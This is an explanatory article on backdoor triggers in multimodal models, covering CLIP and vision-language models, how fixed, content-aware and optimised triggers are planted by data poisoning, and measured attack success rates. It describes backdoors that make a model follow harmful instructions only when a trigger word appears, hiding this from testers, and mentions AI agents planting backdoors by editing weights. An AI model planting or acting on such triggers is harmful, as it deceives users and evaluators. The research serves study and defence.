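# Three families of backdoor triggers for multimodal models: fixed, content-aware and model-optimised

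## What a backdoor trigger is and how the three families differ

A backdoor is a hidden association in a machine-learning model between a trigger, which is a particular pattern, word or property of an input, and an output that an attacker chose in advance. On inputs without the trigger, the model behaves as its users expect. The attacker usually creates the association during training, either by altering some of the training examples or by running the training themselves. Multimodal models combine images, text or sound, and a trigger can appear in any of these. Researchers have made three broad families of triggers. A fixed trigger is the same patch or sentence added to every input, a content-aware trigger changes each input in a way that depends on its content, and a model-optimised trigger is computed from a model's own parameters.

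*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated a backdoor in a network that finds and classifies US road signs. The training set included stop signs that carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note and were labelled "speed limit". The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on clean images, so a user who tested it only on clean images would have had little reason to reject it. Researchers generally treat *BadNets* as the origin of the field, and its method (stamp a pattern on some training images, change their labels, train as usual) is still the standard baseline for newer attacks.

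Adversarial examples also make a model misread an input, but they work on a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker searches for a small change to the input that causes an error. Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". A backdoor trigger, by contrast, relies on the tampering. In their experiments, the yellow square cut a clean network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, which is roughly what one would expect from a sticker that covers part of a sign. The accuracy of a network backdoored to give random wrong labels dropped to 1.3%.

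AnyDoor, an attack on models that answer questions about images, is one borderline case. It plants its "backdoor" after deployment, without changing training, by making an adversarial change to the image. A piece of text then activates it. *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) places AnyDoor midway between adversarial examples and backdoors, while *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among backdoors. If a backdoor requires a tampered model, AnyDoor is an adversarial attack instead.

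### CLIP and vision-language models

Much of the research concerns two kinds of model, one of which is the contrastive model. The best-known example is CLIP, from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one that turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and another that does the same for a text. Both embeddings lie in the same space, so the cosine of the angle between them measures how well the image and text match.

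Training works on batches of N pairs. There are N × N ways to put an image with a caption, and only N of them are right. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the rest. Write sᵢⱼ for the similarity of image i and caption j, and τ for the "temperature", a positive number that controls how heavily the closest wrong matches count. The loss, which Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, give as the common core of such models, is then

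L = (1/2N) Σᵢ [ −log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) − log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first logarithm is for choosing the right caption for image i, and the second is for choosing the right image for caption i. With four pairs and no preference among them, the loss is log 4, about 1.39, and it falls towards zero as the scores of the true pairs rise above the others.

To classify a picture, a user embeds the name or description of each class as text and picks the class whose embedding is closest to the picture's. Training has no class labels, so an attacker uses captions in their place. The backdoor works if the model embeds images containing the trigger near the attacker's chosen text.

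A vision-language model (VLM) writes text. It has three parts: a vision encoder, often the image half of CLIP; a projector, usually a small network, which maps the encoder's output into the space that the language model uses for words; and the language model, which takes the projected image together with the user's prompt and writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on such models, writes the probability of an answer y, given a prompt q and an image I, as a product over tokens:

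p(y | q, I) = p(y₁ | q, I) × p(y₂ | y₁, q, I) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, q, I) × …

In the benchmark's experiments, fine-tuning almost any major part of the model could plant a backdoor. A VLM's open-ended output also changes what counts as a successful attack. The attacker's target for a classifier is a label, but *Phantasia* (2026) defines the target for a VLM as a string of words, which may be the whole answer or appear anywhere in a longer one.

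### Fixed, content-aware and model-optimised triggers

A fixed trigger is the same for every input. Take an image x, a pattern p and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The triggered image is

x' = (1 − m)x + mp

Where m is 0 the image is unchanged, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it, which gives a patch like the yellow square. Setting m to 0.1 everywhere adds a faint overlay to the whole image. The road-sign square doesn't fit the formula exactly, since Gu and colleagues scaled it to the size of each sign. In text, the equivalent is one word or sentence inserted into every prompt. The attacker chooses m and p without using the model. Defenders can use the same formula. Chang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery*, search for a mask and pattern that would push a suspect model towards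 a given label, and treat the result as a candidate trigger.

A content-aware trigger is a transformation of the input,

x' = T(x)

where the change T(x) − x differs from one image to the next. This needs some care, because even a pasted patch changes the pixels by m(p − x), which depends on what the patch covers. What stays constant there is the recipe, m and p. For a content-aware trigger no single m and p will reproduce the change across images. The attack of Prodhan and colleagues, which mixes part of another picture's frequency spectrum into each image, is of this kind.

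The family also includes triggers that are natural properties of the input, in which case T may not need to change anything. *BadNets* already allowed for this by defining a trigger as any property the attacker picks that an input either has or lacks. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) uses ordinary words, so users set off the backdoor by typing normal requests. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searches a training set for a small pattern that many images already share and changes only the labels of those images. This method is hard to place in any scheme because one version of the backdoor is set off by pasting the shared pattern into the corner of any image, which makes a trigger that was natural in training an ordinary fixed patch in use.

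A model-optimised trigger is the solution of a minimisation problem:

d* = arg min over d of L(d; θ)

Here d is the trigger, θ denotes the parameters of the target model or of a stand-in for it, and the loss L is small when inputs with d produce the attacker's target output. The attacker starts from some pattern, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, adjusts the pattern to reduce the loss, and repeats. Liang and colleagues use this method to tune a pattern that resembles a QR code against a reference copy of CLIP. Such a pattern already pushes the model some way towards the target output, so training has less of the association left to create.

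### Where the families overlap

The names of the three families describe two separate properties: whether the trigger varies with the input, and whether the attacker computed it from a model. A trigger can have both, and this combination predates the work on VLMs. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), Nguyen and Tran trained a classifier together with a generator network that makes a separate pattern for each image. The classifier had to give the attacker's label to an image carrying its own pattern, and the true label to a clean image or one carrying a pattern made for another image. They also had to penalise the generator for making similar patterns for different images, because without that penalty it produced the same trigger for every image.

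*IAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) brought the same combination to VLMs that locate objects in pictures. The attacker trains a generator together with the VLM. The attacker then names any object in an image, and the generator uses the image and the name to make a faint pattern specific to that image. With the pattern added, the backdoored VLM points to that object whatever the user asked for.

| | No model consulted | Computed from a model |
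|---|---|---|
| **Same for every input** | Fixed: the yellow square of Gu and colleagues; one inserted word | Model-optimised: the QR-style pattern of Liang and colleagues |
| **Varies with the input** | Content-aware: the frequency mixing of Prodhan and colleagues | Both: the generators of *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* and of Li and colleagues |

Recent surveys and benchmarks mostly divide the field in other ways. The closest match is the taxonomy of Chang and colleagues, which describes a trigger by six properties. Two of these correspond to the rows and columns above: "genericity" (one trigger for all samples, or a specific one for each) and "optimality" (handcrafted or optimised).

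Abbasi and colleagues classify triggers by appearance, as patches, blended or frequency patterns, semantic attributes such as a pair of glasses, or geometric transformations. They cover dependence on the input separately. This is reasonable for a survey, but the label "frequency" doesn't determine which of the three families a trigger belongs to. For example, the same sine wave added to every image is both a frequency trigger and a fixed one. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) sort VLM triggers by whether they appear in the text, the image or both, and mention that many of the image triggers are optimised.

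The division into static and dynamic triggers is the easiest to misread, because "dynamic" only means that the trigger changes. Lee and colleagues use a version of this division, with three types of fixed trigger (local, global and multiple) and one dynamic type. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes one technique that draws triggers at random from a preset distribution, regardless of the picture or the model, and another that trains a trigger generator jointly with the target model. Both are dynamic, but only the second involves optimisation. The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) has a similar gap. It lists static patches, semantic triggers and associations across modalities as trigger types, but its table of attacks includes an "optimized trigger" that is not on the list.

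### Measuring an attack

Three numbers appear in nearly every experiment. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered or added. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. It is hard to interpret without the accuracy of a model without the backdoor for comparison.

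Suppose an attacker puts 300 altered pairs into a training set of 100,000, a poisoning rate of 0.3%. On 1,000 clean test images, a model trained without the altered pairs gets 700 right and the backdoored model gets 692, so the backdoor lowers clean accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, to 69.2%. The attacker then adds the trigger to all 1,000 images, and the backdoored model gives 950 of them the target label, "banana", so the attack success rate (ASR) is 95%.

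That figure is slightly too high if 100 of the test images show bananas, because a model with no backdoor could score 10% just by recognising them. Dabholkar and colleagues count only images that the backdoored model does not assign to the target without the trigger. If the model recognises all 100 bananas with or without the trigger, the ASR becomes 850 out of 900, or 94.4%. This correction lowers the ASR considerably for weak attacks but hardly changes it for strong ones.

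For VLMs the baseline can be far from zero. One attack in *BackdoorVLM* is designed to make a model follow harmful instructions it should refuse. Before any tampering, LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM, already followed 35.6% of them, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed 7.5%. An ASR of 40% would therefore be a rise of 4.4 percentage points for LLaVA and 32.5 for Qwen. For this reason the benchmark reports the rate of the target behaviour both with and without the trigger.

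### What the attacker can change and see

In data poisoning, the attacker can alter training examples but not the training procedure. For example, they might plant image-caption pairs on web pages and wait for a developer to collect them. Under training control, the attacker trains or fine-tunes a model that others later use, for instance by publishing it on a model-sharing site. *BackdoorVLM* expresses the difference through the training loss, which has a clean part and a poisoned part. An attacker who only poisons data has to accept the developer's loss for both parts, weighted equally. An attacker who controls training can reweight or replace these losses, for example to preserve clean behaviour while adding the backdoor. Backdoors no longer strictly require training, since Dabholkar and colleagues had AI agents plant them by editing a VLM's weights directly.

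An attacker can know something about a model without controlling its training. *MTAttack* (2025) assumes a "grey-box" attacker, who supplies poisoned data and does not run the training, but who knows that the victim's VLM uses a public image encoder such as CLIP's. That is enough to optimise a trigger. A model-optimised trigger therefore requires access to the model or to something similar, and a generator that learns jointly with the model also requires control over training. A fixed trigger requires neither access to the model nor control over its training.

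Published attacks often assume more access than their triggers need. Prodhan and colleagues can compute their trigger without a model, but they assume full knowledge of the victim model and control of its fine-tuning because they use a special loss to protect its behaviour on clean inputs. Comparing the ASR of two attacks without checking what access each assumes would credit the trigger with success that came from the extra access.

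Triggers also differ in whether the attacker needs access to inputs when the model is used. A patch works only if the attacker can get it into the image. Natural-word triggers don't require this access, and *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* assumes the attacker has no access to user inputs once the model is deployed. However, the attacker can then no longer choose when the backdoor fires.

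### Four meanings of stealth

Authors call an attack stealthy in at least four senses, and success in one says little about the others.

Stealth most often means that a person looking at the triggered input notices nothing. Two measures, PSNR and SSIM, are used to estimate this by comparing the original image with the altered one, and higher values mean the two are closer. PSNR is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared difference between the images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If every pixel moves by 4 of its 255 brightness levels, PSNR is about 36 decibels. SSIM compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images. Measures of this kind can disagree. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten attacks on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image, had a better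 PSNR than a plain patch (31.5 against 25.8), but the patch changed the image less when the changes were added up over all pixels (13.2 against 46.5).

Stealth in the training data is a separate property, which matters when someone screens the examples before training. In image-caption pairs, a caption can reveal the attack by describing something that is not in the picture, even if the picture looks perfect. Liang and colleagues therefore insert the target phrase into the original caption, whereas earlier attacks replaced the whole caption. Lee and colleagues leave every training image untouched, but anyone who checks the labels can still find the wrong ones. An attack can also use a weaker trigger in training than in testing. Tajalli and colleagues measured a PSNR of 28.7 for one patch attack's training trigger and 18.2 for its test trigger, so its invisibility score depends on which images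 are measured.

A defender who has only the finished model may look for traces of a backdoor in its weights. Tajalli and colleagues measured how strongly a trigger changes the activity of the model's internal channels. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the data poisoned, the figure was 3.9 for the plain patch and 10.7 for the warp. The warp also scored higher on the other three datasets, although it was better hidden than the patch by PSNR on all four. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) similarly reports that invisible triggers can stand out more than patches and overlays in the features that a model computes from its inputs. These results are for image classifiers and may not carry over to CLIP or VLMs. Low figures also need checking against the ASR, because they can mean that the backdoor barely works. One attack in Tajalli and colleagues' comparison scored only 0.39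 on one dataset, but its ASR there was about 1%.

The last sense concerns outputs. The model must stay accurate on clean inputs, since a visible drop in quality will draw attention. For a VLM, the triggered answer also has to pass as normal. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two attacks designed for this. TrojVLM adds a loss term that keeps the rest of the answer coherent and true to the image while the attacker's text is inserted. VLOOD has the same aim but works without access to the original training data. Prodhan and colleagues set a similar standard, that the answer with the inserted words removed should be indistinguishable from the answer to the clean image. A classifier's triggered output, by contrast, is a single wrong label, so anyone who compares it with the picture can see the mistake.

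## A fixed patch planted in CLIP's training data

The first backdoor in a contrastive image-text model used a small black-and-white checkerboard as its trigger. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, added it to a few hundred images in a training set of three million, which was enough to make CLIP misclassify many other pictures with a checkerboard in the corner. They wrote that the attack needed no new technical ideas. The new result was that poisoning 0.01% of the training set was enough, when earlier attacks on ordinary classifiers had needed about 1% on average. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the earlier attacks kept the labels correct and this one uses false captions.

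### The procedure

The attack uses data poisoning alone. Suppose the target class is "basketball". The attacker gathers captions that mention basketball, takes images of unrelated things, puts a checkerboard of 16 × 16 pixels on each image, and gives each one a caption from the collection. The poisoned set is

P = { (xᵢ ⊕ b, cᵢ) }

where xᵢ ⊕ b is image i with the patch b laid over it, and cᵢ is a caption about the target class. The images measure 224 × 224 pixels, so the patch covers about 0.5% of each. A developer then trains CLIP on the clean and poisoned pairs together, which should move images with the checkerboard towards the basketball captions.

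Carlini and Terzis found their captions by searching the training set for the name of the class. This method is crude, since a search for "basketball" also returns a caption about a basketball hoop on the side of a house, but most of the captions described the right thing, and that was enough. They could have used the 80 stock phrases that CLIP's users usually use to describe classes, such as "a toy basketball", but for the backdoor they assumed that the attacker doesn't know how people will use the model.

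### Why the captions vary

In ordinary classification, if an attacker labels a picture of a dog as a basketball, the model can fit the example only by mapping the image to that label. A contrastive model lowers its loss by bringing the embeddings of the dog picture and the basketball caption closer together, and it can do this by moving either one or both. The attacker needs the image embedding to move, because if only the caption embedding moves, the model changes how it represents that one caption without learning anything about the checkerboard.

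Using many different captions makes training more likely to change the image encoder than the text encoder. To fit 300 bad pairs, the text encoder would have to shift its embeddings of up to 300 different captions, and genuine basketball photographs elsewhere in the data would counteract those shifts. The image encoder only has to treat the checkerboard as a sign of basketball. The images have to vary for a similar reason. If every bad pair used the same dog, the model could learn to associate that dog with basketball and ignore the checkerboard. Carlini and Terzis tried this as a separate attack on one chosen picture, and it needed far fewer bad pairs. Three in three million changed the picture's label to the attacker's choice 40% of the time.

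Carlini and Terzis did not test this account of the captions by varying the captions alone. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test in *ToxicTextCLIP*. They gave each of 24 images 35 captions about a wrong class and varied how they generated the captions. The model assigned 75% of the images to that wrong class with a standard method, and 95.8% with the method that produced the most varied wording. The difference is five images, so it's suggestive at best. They also combined the checkerboard attack with their own captions, selected both for variety and for settings that suit the target class. The attacker's target then came first in 85.7% of retrieval tests, up from 79.3%.

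Evidence also suggests that an attack can work without much variety in its captions. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) replaced the captions with stock phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and reached much higher success rates than the original study. One likely reason is that users classify images by comparing them with the same phrases, so the poisoned pairs train the model on almost exactly the comparison the attacker wants to corrupt.

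### What happened to the embeddings

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP with a convolutional ResNet-50 image encoder on Conceptual Captions, about three million captioned images from the web. Each model held only one backdoor, so they trained 32 models for each of three poisoning rates, which took about 10,000 hours of GPU time. With 300 poisoned pairs (0.01%), the attack success rate was about 50% in zero-shot classification, where the model compares images with class descriptions. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower clean accuracy. The lowest poisoning rate is uncertain because the paper's text gives it as 0.0005%, while the plot starts at 150 pairs, or 0.005%.

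The embeddings suggest that the backdoor works by making the patch largely override the rest of the picture. Two natural images chosen at random had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, while two images with the checkerboard had an average of 0.78. A patched dog and a patched bridge therefore have similar embeddings, even though more than 99% of their pixels have nothing in common. Bansal and colleagues measured the same effect with a faint overlay instead of a patch, comparing each image with its own triggered copy. Converted to cosine similarity, their figures are about 0.8 for a clean model and 0.19 for the backdoored one. In the backdoored model, adding the trigger therefore moved an image's embedding almost as far as replacing the image with a different one.

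The loss never compares one image with another, and poisoned pairs rarely appear in the same training batch. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that, with batches of 1,024 pairs and a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a poisoned pair is the only poisoned pair in its batch about 90% of the time. The patched images' embeddings end up close together because training moves each of them separately towards captions about the same thing.

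Carlini and Terzis turned this clustering into a cheaper measure of success, the backdoor z-score:

z = (mean similarity of triggered images − mean similarity of clean images) / standard deviation of the clean similarities

For the model above, the z-score is about 5. (The paper's printed formula divides by the variance, but the reported values fit the standard deviation.) The z-score varies less between training runs than ASR does, so eight models per setting were enough for the experiments that followed. It is only a proxy, because a high z-score means that the model will tend to give triggered images the same label, but not necessarily the attacker's label.

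That gap may matter for a result that Carlini and Terzis could not explain. Besides zero-shot classification, they tested a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings of labelled images. In the attack on single pictures, the probe was vulnerable exactly when the zero-shot classifier was, but with the backdoor, the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable when the probe was not.

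One possible explanation is that the poisoned pairs pull patched images towards the target's captions, which would affect the probe less because it doesn't use text, whereas a zero-shot classifier does. The probe was trained only on embeddings of clean images. If patched images are embedded in a region far from all of these, the probe might assign them to a class other than the target. It should then give most of them the same wrong label, which would be easy to check. But this doesn't explain why the two classifiers agreed when the attack targeted a single picture. The zero-shot ASR may overstate the danger for a developer who uses CLIP only as a source of embeddings.

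### Patch size, position and scale

With 75 poisoned pairs, a 2 × 2 pixel patch failed and a 4 × 4 patch began to work. The z-score kept rising as the patch grew to 16 × 16. A 32 × 32 patch brought no clear gain and perhaps a slight loss, so an attacker gets little from using a larger, more conspicuous patch.

The best position for the patch depended on the number of poisoned pairs. Carlini and Terzis expected a patch always in the upper left corner to be easier to learn than one in random places, and with 75 pairs it was, with a z-score of 2.5 compared with nearly zero. Above about 300 pairs, random placement became much the stronger attack. It also made the trigger easier to use, because the patch worked wherever it appeared in a test image, while a model trained on corner patches responded less when the patch was elsewhere. The model seems able to learn the patch only in a fixed place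 when it has few examples, and to need more before it can recognise the patch anywhere.

Larger models were easier to attack. A model with one million parameters never acquired the backdoor. At five million parameters, the results varied between training runs, with z-scores from 0.3 to 5.4. At 30 million, every run had a z-score between 5.1 and 5.9.

Dataset size made little difference. With 300 poisoned pairs, the z-score stayed about the same whether the training set had 50,000 pairs or three million, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, the z-score held steady for training sets of up to one million pairs but dropped at two and three million. The number of poisoned pairs therefore seems to matter more than their share of the data, at least once there are enough of them, so a bigger dataset may not dilute the poison.

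### How much data the attack needs

Later experiments with the same kind of patch and the same ResNet-50 encoder found the attack easier than the original figure of 50% suggests.

| Experiment | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs | Zero-shot ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million | 300 (0.01%) | about 50% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 3 million | 75 (0.0025%) | 95.3% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 3 million | 300 (0.01%) | 98.1% |
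| Bansal and colleagues | 3 million | 1,500 (0.05%) | 99.9% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 500,000 | 1,500 (0.3%) | 99.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2.3 million | about 230 (0.01%) | 100% |

The same number of poisoned pairs in the same dataset gave about 50% in one study and 98.1% in another. The stock captions are probably part of the reason, and the choice of target may be another. Both later groups always used "banana", which Huang and colleagues picked partly because it is common in Conceptual Captions. Carlini and Terzis drew target classes at random, and many classes are rare in this kind of data. Yao and colleagues found that in a collection of a million captions, more than half of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had fewer than 30 captions each. The training settings also differed, including the number of passes over the data, which was 64 for Bansal and colleagues and 30 for Carlini and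 Terzis. No experiment separates these causes, so the 50% is best read as an average over easy and hard targets under one training recipe.

The encoder also matters. For ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image encoder, Huang and colleagues report 99.8% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, ten times the rate they used for ResNet-50.

Poisoned pairs also take effect quickly. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) found in *Better Safe than Sorry* that, at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the similarity of image and caption no longer distinguished poisoned pairs from clean ones after a single pass through the data. Triggers in the text need similarly few poisoned pairs. Yao and colleagues added a fixed word or sentence to captions, and with 50 to 75 poisoned pairs in a million, the attacker's target appeared among the top ten search results more than 80% of the time. On a noisier dataset, they needed 75 to 250.

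Text-only language models follow the same pattern as Carlini and Terzis's dataset experiment. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) backdoored models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 250 poisoned documents each, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. These models have a different training objective from CLIP, so the result is an analogy and not evidence about CLIP.

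The question is still open for CLIP at full scale, because the from-scratch experiments used far fewer than the 400 million pairs OpenAI trained on. Huang and colleagues reached a 100% ASR on a dataset of about 12 million pairs, but they kept the poisoning rate at 0.01%, so the number of poisoned pairs grew with the dataset. The weakening that Carlini and Terzis saw with 75 poisoned pairs suggests that the number needed rises somewhat with scale. Bansal and colleagues avoided the problem by fine-tuning OpenAI's finished model on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. They got an ASR of 94.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 59.6% to 58.4%. That attack requires someone to download and use the altered model.

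A dataset may contain a backdoor that nobody planted. Huang and colleagues found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake in Conceptual Captions, all with the same caption. They computed a trigger from these pictures. With this trigger, their own CLIP model matched 92.4% of test images to the cake caption, and a public model trained on a related dataset matched 98.9%. As a check, they repeated the procedure for "great white shark", and the resulting triggers reached only 45.4% and 13.1%. The check is imperfect because they started the cake trigger from a picture of the cake and the shark triggers from random noise. The difference is still large, and it fits the view that repeating an image with the same caption is enough to create a backdoor.

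### A cheap trigger that is easy to see

The checkerboard's main advantage is that an attacker can plant it by poisoning training data, without controlling the training itself. Liang and colleagues consider data poisoning more realistic than training control, because developers rely on web collections too large to clean thoroughly. Poisoning can also be cheap. Many datasets are lists of links, so whoever buys an expired domain can change the images behind its links. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate of $10 to poison 0.01% of a web-scale dataset this way, and $10,000 for 0.1%. However, the captions are already stored in the dataset, so the attacker would have to find links whose captions already mention the target.

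The drawback is that anyone who looks at a triggered picture can see the square. Kuniyilh and Machacy describe static patches as "visually obvious". In the training data, the mismatch between image and caption is also a sign of tampering.

An attacker can remove the mismatch between image and caption by patching only images whose captions already mention the target, but this weakens the attack. With 1,500 such pairs, Bansal and colleagues measured an ASR of 83.6%, against 99.9% with false captions. Huang and colleagues got 95.0% with ResNet-50 at a poisoning rate of 0.07%, but only 19.0% with ViT-B/16. The real bananas in these images also predict the caption, so relying on the patch helps the model less.

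Using the same patch everywhere produces a tight cluster of embeddings, which Huang and colleagues found helps a defender filter the data. But Bansal and colleagues found that when clean data was scarce, patches were harder to remove by clean fine-tuning than overlays or warps.

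## Fixed words and sentences against fixed images

Carlini and Terzis backdoored CLIP with 300 patched images among three million. In a VLM, a small patch can fail completely at a hundred times that poisoning rate. In one experiment, *BackdoorVLM* fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on about 20,000 clean examples and 200 that paired a patched image with a stock refusal. The patch had an ASR of 0%, whereas a rare word planted in the prompts reached 100% with the same number of poisoned examples.

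### Twelve attacks and five goals

The researchers ran 12 data-poisoning attacks on two open VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Training updated the language model and the projector but left the vision encoder frozen, as is common when training a VLM to follow instructions about images.

Three attacks put the trigger in the prompt: one rare word at a random position, four rare words scattered through the text, or an innocuous sentence about a film at the end. Five others use the image. The simplest adds a 30 × 30 pixel patch of random noise at a random position. Another blends a cartoon character into the whole photograph at 20% strength. A third adds a sine wave to every pixel, and a fourth replaces the user's photograph with one fixed picture. The fifth, Shadowcast, makes subtle changes to training images so that the model confuses two concepts. It scored 0% in the one test where it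 applied, but it was designed for similar concepts, and the test required swapping a car for a banana.

The other four attacks combine text and image. The simplest uses the rare word and the noise patch together. Dual-Key and VL-Trojan use optimised patches, and a simplified version of MABA adapts its marks to the prompt and the image. Eight of the 12 attacks use fixed triggers.

The benchmark has five goals:

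- Forced refusal: the model gives the same stock refusal to any request.
- Malicious injection: the model answers normally, then adds a sentence that the attacker chose.
- Jailbreak: the model follows harmful instructions that it should refuse.
- Concept substitution: the model writes "banana" where it should write "car".
- Perceptual hijack: the model describes the *Mona Lisa*, whatever the picture shows.

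### Results at a poisoning rate of about 1%

The table gives the ASR, in per cent, of the fixed triggers for forced refusal and for concept substitution, which was the hardest goal.

| Trigger | Refusal, LLaVA | Refusal, Qwen | Substitution, LLaVA | Substitution, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 100.0 | 99.9 | 73.0 | 77.5 |
| Four rare words | 100.0 | 99.9 | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| Sentence | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.1 | 18.2 |
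| Small noise patch | 0.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 | 19.9 |
| Sine wave | 0.0 | 14.0 | 25.1 | 23.4 |
| Faint overlay | 97.3 | 64.3 | 70.2 | 36.3 |
| Replacement picture | 99.9 | 94.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Rare word and patch | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.5 | 38.8 |

Text triggers had ASRs of at least 97.6% on both models for every goal except concept substitution. The overlay did almost as well on LLaVA but was much weaker on Qwen, where its ASR for malicious injection was only 29.9%. The two models differ in their encoders, language models and earlier training, so the reason for this gap isn't clear. The replacement picture worked well on both models, but it removes the image the user wanted to ask about.

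Concept substitution is harder because the model can't produce the same output each time. It has to answer the question, detect that the answer involves a car, and change only that word. The training data included normal answers about cars to stop the substitution from spreading to clean inputs, but it still spread in some models. The LLaVA model trained with the patch wrote "banana" for "car" in 11.2% of tests without the trigger, and adding the patch raised that rate by only 5.9 percentage points.

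After the researchers planted the one-word trigger in the jailbreak tests, LLaVA followed 99.7% of the harmful instructions that contained the word. Without the word, the model followed none, down from 35.6% before any tampering, because the attacker's data also paired trigger-free harmful instructions with refusals. A tester who didn't know the word would have concluded that the backdoored model was safer than the original.

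Clean accuracy dropped slightly. On a standard set of questions about images, LLaVA's score fell from 76.7 to about 75.2 and Qwen's from 83.1 to about 81.7. Fine-tuning itself probably caused most of the drop, since LLaVA scored 75.3 even when the patch failed to create a backdoor.

### Poisoning rate and number of examples

Models can learn the small patch when given more poisoned examples. Increasing the number from 200 to about 1,000, a poisoning rate of roughly 5%, raised its ASR for forced refusal on LLaVA from 0% to 99.0%. In further runs at 5%, with different fine-tuning methods and different parts of the model tuned, its ASR was between 99.3% and 100%. The sine wave's ASR rose from 0% to 98.8%. The patch was still less effective for more visual goals, reaching 71.7% for concept substitution and 65.4% for perceptual hijack.

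Repeating the same 200 examples for up to five passes, instead of two, also helped. The patch's ASR rose quickly for goals that concern the wording of the answer, but not reliably for the visual ones. The total number of times the patch appears in training therefore seems to matter, and the 400 appearances in two passes were too few.

The clean data stayed at about 20,000 examples throughout, so these results don't show whether the poisoning rate or the number of poisoned examples matters more. The text-only experiments of Souly and colleagues suggest that the number matters more. In their experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor both the smallest model, where they made up 0.0035% of the training text, and the largest, where they made up 0.00016%. They found much the same in fine-tuning, which is closer to the VLM experiments. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to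 comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, its ASR depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

If VLMs behave the same way, 200 examples with a rare word might be enough in a much larger fine-tuning set. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive realistic safety training.

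### Why a larger trigger is easier to learn

At a 1% rate, the two image triggers that worked best were the overlay and the replacement picture, both of which cover the whole image. *BackdoorVLM* proposes that they worked best because of the area they cover. The paper examines two photographs with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a model's output. The highlighted area concentrated on the patch when that was the trigger, but spread across the picture with the overlay, which suggests that the model could recognise the overlay from only part of it.

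This fits how a vision encoder works. It divides an image into tiles and produces an embedding for each. An overlay changes every tile, while a small patch directly changes only a few. In these experiments, the patch was also in a different place each time. Carlini and Terzis had found in CLIP that random placement made the checkerboard much harder to learn from a few examples.

The attention maps are weak evidence because they cover only two photographs. The sine wave is also a problem for the explanation, because it too covers the whole image but did no better than the patch for forced refusal on LLaVA at 1%. The researchers attribute this to the model's robustness to frequency patterns, but that mostly restates the result.

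Alternatively, the encoder may have to recognise the trigger as a picture of something. The overlay shows a cartoon character, which an encoder trained on captioned images is likely to represent well, whereas noise and sine waves don't depict anything. The benchmark's triggers don't separate the effect of area from that of recognisability. Comparing a small recognisable sticker with a full-size layer of noise would help to do so.

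The frozen vision encoder probably contributed as well. CLIP's image encoder could adapt to the checkerboard during training, but LLaVA's was frozen, so the projector and language model had to rely on whatever trace of the patch its embeddings already contained. At a 5% rate, the patch's ASR for perceptual hijack was 85.6% when the researchers trained only the encoder and 45.7% when they trained only the language model. For forced refusal, both versions exceeded 99%. Repeating this comparison at 1%, where the patch failed, would be more informative.

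### Triggers in two parts

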